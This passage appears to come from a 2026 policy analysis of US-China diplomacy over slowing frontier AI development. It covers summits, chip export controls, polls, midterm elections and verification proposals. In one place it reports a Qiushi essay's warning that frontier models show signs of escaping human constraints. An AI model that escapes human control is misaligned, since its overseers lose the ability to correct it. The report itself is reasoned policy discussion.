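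Trump told the leaders that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. He also said that the technology had harmful elements that needed careful management, and according to the Chinese ministry, he called for cooperation on it. On the same trip, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin pledged a dialogue on nuclear risks but made no new arms-control agreement. Vague promises were therefore normal at this summit, even on nuclear arms, which the governments have sixty years of practice negotiating.

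Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Tariffs are likely to take up much of that meeting. George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, said that farm trade is easier to advance than AI or chip controls, and that early results on farm trade could build trust (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

### Why Beijing suspects a slowdown

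From Beijing's point of view, the United States has been trying since 2022 to slow AI down in China alone. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes American policy as an effort to slow Chinese companies' work on advanced models. American officials say much the same. In the interview in which he praised the military understanding, Bessent also said American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models.

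Tong Zhao, an expert on nuclear arms control at the Carnegie Endowment, says that Chinese strategists are generally skeptical of agreements with a technologically superior country. The "unequal treaties" that foreign powers imposed on China in the 19th century have left officials wary of deals that might slow the country's development or keep it in second place. Some in China also fear that sharing safety data is a trick to steal technical secrets. American diplomats, for their part, complain that China uses dialogue for political gain. In 2022, for example, China ended climate talks because Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, had visited Taiwan (*MAD problem*).

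Trump thinks a slowdown would let China catch up, and Beijing thinks it would preserve the American lead. Both objections are right, but about different kinds of slowdown.

If both countries agreed not to go beyond today's most capable systems, China, which is about seven months behind on Epoch AI's average, could keep working until it caught up. Trump fears losing the American lead this way. If they agreed instead to each advance at half their usual speed, China would stay just as far behind in capability but would need about fourteen months to reach the current American level, which is what Beijing fears.

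Export controls make both kinds of slowdown worse for China. They slow its progress toward a ceiling, and under a speed limit they let the United States build up far more chips than China for when the agreement ends. A Chinese negotiator would therefore probably ask for a ceiling and relief from the controls, while an American negotiator would want a speed limit and no relief.

The United States and China could also agree on a fixed ratio of computing power. The great powers did this with battleships in 1922, when they allowed the United States and Britain five tons each for every three allowed to Japan. The limit lasted more than a decade, but many Japanese officers resented the lower figure, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave. China now has about one-seventh as much computing power as the United States, so a ratio based on current holdings would be much harder for China to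 accept than the battleship ratio was for Japan.

How much Beijing would value relief from the controls is unclear. Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, is the best China can buy under license, and Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few because the country is trying to build its own supply. He has a political interest in making the controls look harmless. But if he is right, China now values independence from American suppliers more than extra chips. In that case, offering more H200s would win few concessions, though offering better chips or the machines that make them might win more.

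The November restrictions were also badly timed. Tightening the controls three days before a summit was unlikely to ease any suspicion in Beijing that Washington wants to contain China. Analysts who spoke to CNA for *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) named the new chip curbs among the things that could test the détente.

### The party journal's warning

Chinese institutions are taking the danger more seriously despite suspicion of American motives. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, published by Tech Policy Press, cites Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who pointed to guidance in which a key Chinese technical committee publicly and realistically assessed the weaknesses of Chinese models. China has regulated generative AI since 2023.

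In November 2026 the essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*, Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk yet from such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The same month, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, the news site ifeng reported.

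The party may have had several reasons for publishing the essay, which does not set policy. Xi wants China to help write global rules on AI, and a frightening account of the technology supports the case for such rules. But the party's own journal seems unlikely to warn of human extinction if its leaders thought the subject was an American trick. They probably reject an American proposal to slow down without dismissing the danger behind it.

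That distinction matters because, in a stag hunt, each side holds back only if it believes in the danger and trusts its rival to hold back too. The essay is some evidence that the belief is spreading in Beijing, but it gives neither side more reason to trust the other.

### Pressure on American politicians

Most American voters would like AI to develop more slowly. In a September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55 percent said slowing it would be good. When a 2025 Gallup survey asked people to choose between two policies, 80 percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI capabilities developed more slowly, and 9 percent wanted capabilities to develop as fast as possible even with fewer such rules. The Future of Life Institute, which is not neutral on this subject, found in October 2025 that 64 percent wanted developers not to build superhuman AI until it is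 proven safe and controllable, or not to build it at all.

These polls measure a preference, not what people would give up for it. Trump argues that a slowdown would hand the lead to China, but none of the three questions mentions China. Support might fall if they did. It might also rise if they asked about a limit that China had accepted too, which is the kind an international agreement would set.

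In the November midterm elections, Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. Candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI*. Voters also sided against data centers in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures, according to a CNBC count reported by Political Wire. Few of these complaints are about losing control of AI, but politicians who want to slow data centers to keep electricity bills down could vote for limits that people who fear superintelligence also want.

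The AI industry spent heavily to prevent this. Leading the Future, a campaign group whose backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. The industry's groups did poorly and the pro-safety groups did well, according to *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, a November 2026 analysis by the newsletter Transformer. It judged that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures, so the results are stronger evidence that the industry's spending failed to protect it than that the public wants a slowdown.

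The new Congress takes office in January 2027 and can pass laws, but Trump can veto them until January 2029. A formal treaty needs two thirds of the Senate, and no recent majority has come close to that on its own. A president can make an executive agreement without the Senate, as presidents often do, but the next president can cancel it. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that relations would be fine "as long as you and I are in charge", but an agreement meant to last five years or more would outlast Trump's term.

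Congress may also make a deal harder. The Democratic victory brings more support for regulating AI at home, but members of both parties want stricter chip controls on China. The scandal over Jensen Huang's relationship with an alleged Chinese spy has also made leniency look worse. Congress could therefore support slowing AI in America but oppose loosening chip controls, the concession most likely to win China's agreement.

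### More than $3 trillion in commitments

By late October, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed to more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported in The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*. That is about a tenth of annual US economic output, but the total includes some unrelated items and leases of up to 30 years, so the companies will pay it over a long time.

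Much of this money goes to builders, landowners, power companies and lenders, who will all want the payments to continue. They are likely to complain to politicians who vote for a slowdown. AI companies also can't cancel a long lease just because the government has told them to stop training bigger models.

These people would object more to a cap on the number of chips than to a pause on training alone, because a cap would leave buildings partly empty. But a cap would help the agreement last. Every year of construction before an agreement adds to the number of people who would lose from it.

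### What is known about pressure in China

Xi faces no election, and censorship makes public opinion hard to read. The limited evidence suggests that the Chinese public puts less pressure on its government to slow AI down than the American public does. In a 2024 Ipsos survey cited in Stanford's 2025 AI Index, 83 percent of respondents in China thought that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 percent in the United States. Ipsos surveys people online, though, and its Chinese respondents are more urban and better educated than the country as a whole.

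Chinese developers have investors to satisfy too. Zhipu and MiniMax sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Beijing can overrule shareholders more easily than Washington can. In 2020, for example, Chinese regulators stopped the share sale of the payments company Ant Group two days before trading was due to start.

The Chinese government's economic plans depend heavily on AI, but mostly on using it. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70 percent of their potential use by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. A limit on new frontier models would interfere less with that plan than with American companies' promises to investors. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that American fears of a race may rest on a misreading of China's priorities, and that talk of a race damages cooperation. This is probably partly right,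 but it can't be the whole truth, because Chinese companies also release models only a few months behind the American frontier.

The Chinese Communist Party has a motive of its own to restrain AI, which is to stay in power. In September, the foreign ministry dismissed talk of a slowdown, and The Guardian's report on this also included a warning from China's spy chief about a threat to party rule. A government that worries about losing control of its population has good reason to worry about AI systems that nobody controls, but it might also conclude that it needs the most powerful ones for itself.

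### "Never" or "not yet"

Observers disagree about where these events lead. Before the first summit, Scott Singer of Carnegie thought there would never be a good time for AI diplomacy between the two countries, but that 2026 was much better than 2024 (Singer (2026)). He later judged that China's rejection in September probably reflected geopolitics, not a permanent position, and might change as Chinese companies saw more signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. His colleague Anton Leicht focused on Washington, which would have to back whatever standard the industry agreed on and eventually take it abroad. He saw no interest from Trump and thought Congress was unlikely to act in time.

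The full headline of the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) also advised readers not to count the two leaders out. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, did not expect the September dialogue to produce a treaty but wanted officials to use it to begin discussing how to moderate the speed of AI development. Neither government has reported any such discussion. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthrough at the Washington summit. Analysts quoted in The News International's *Was AI the real breakthrough at Xi-Trump summit?* (2026) thought the AI channel would matter more in the long run than the tariff truce.

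*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) argues that governments could simply give auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies, without the futuristic technology that skeptics say is needed to make a deal with China cheat-proof. The September refusals fit the paper's view that politics is the immediate obstacle. Trump objected that China would catch up, and Beijing objected to containment, so neither was rejecting an inspection plan. But this doesn't show that they would accept inspections, because they never got as far as negotiating about them.

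As of the end of 2026, both governments had said no to a slowdown when asked, the United States had tightened its chip controls three days before a summit, and nothing the two had agreed to would delay a training run. These facts support the view that they will never agree to slow down, but the reasons they gave for refusing depend on the terms. Trump's objection is strongest against a slowdown that America undertakes alone, and China's is strongest against one that leaves the export controls in place. Either government might respond differently to other terms, but neither has offered any.

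"Not yet" also has a weakness, because anyone can say it after any number of refusals. It would be more convincing if the two governments took steps that only make sense if they might accept limits. They could publish a shared definition of an AI incident, bring chip controls into the dialogue, or pay for joint research on verification. By early December they had done none of these publicly. They had gone from no official contact on AI to a regular dialogue in about six months, which is fast for diplomacy, though AI was developing faster.
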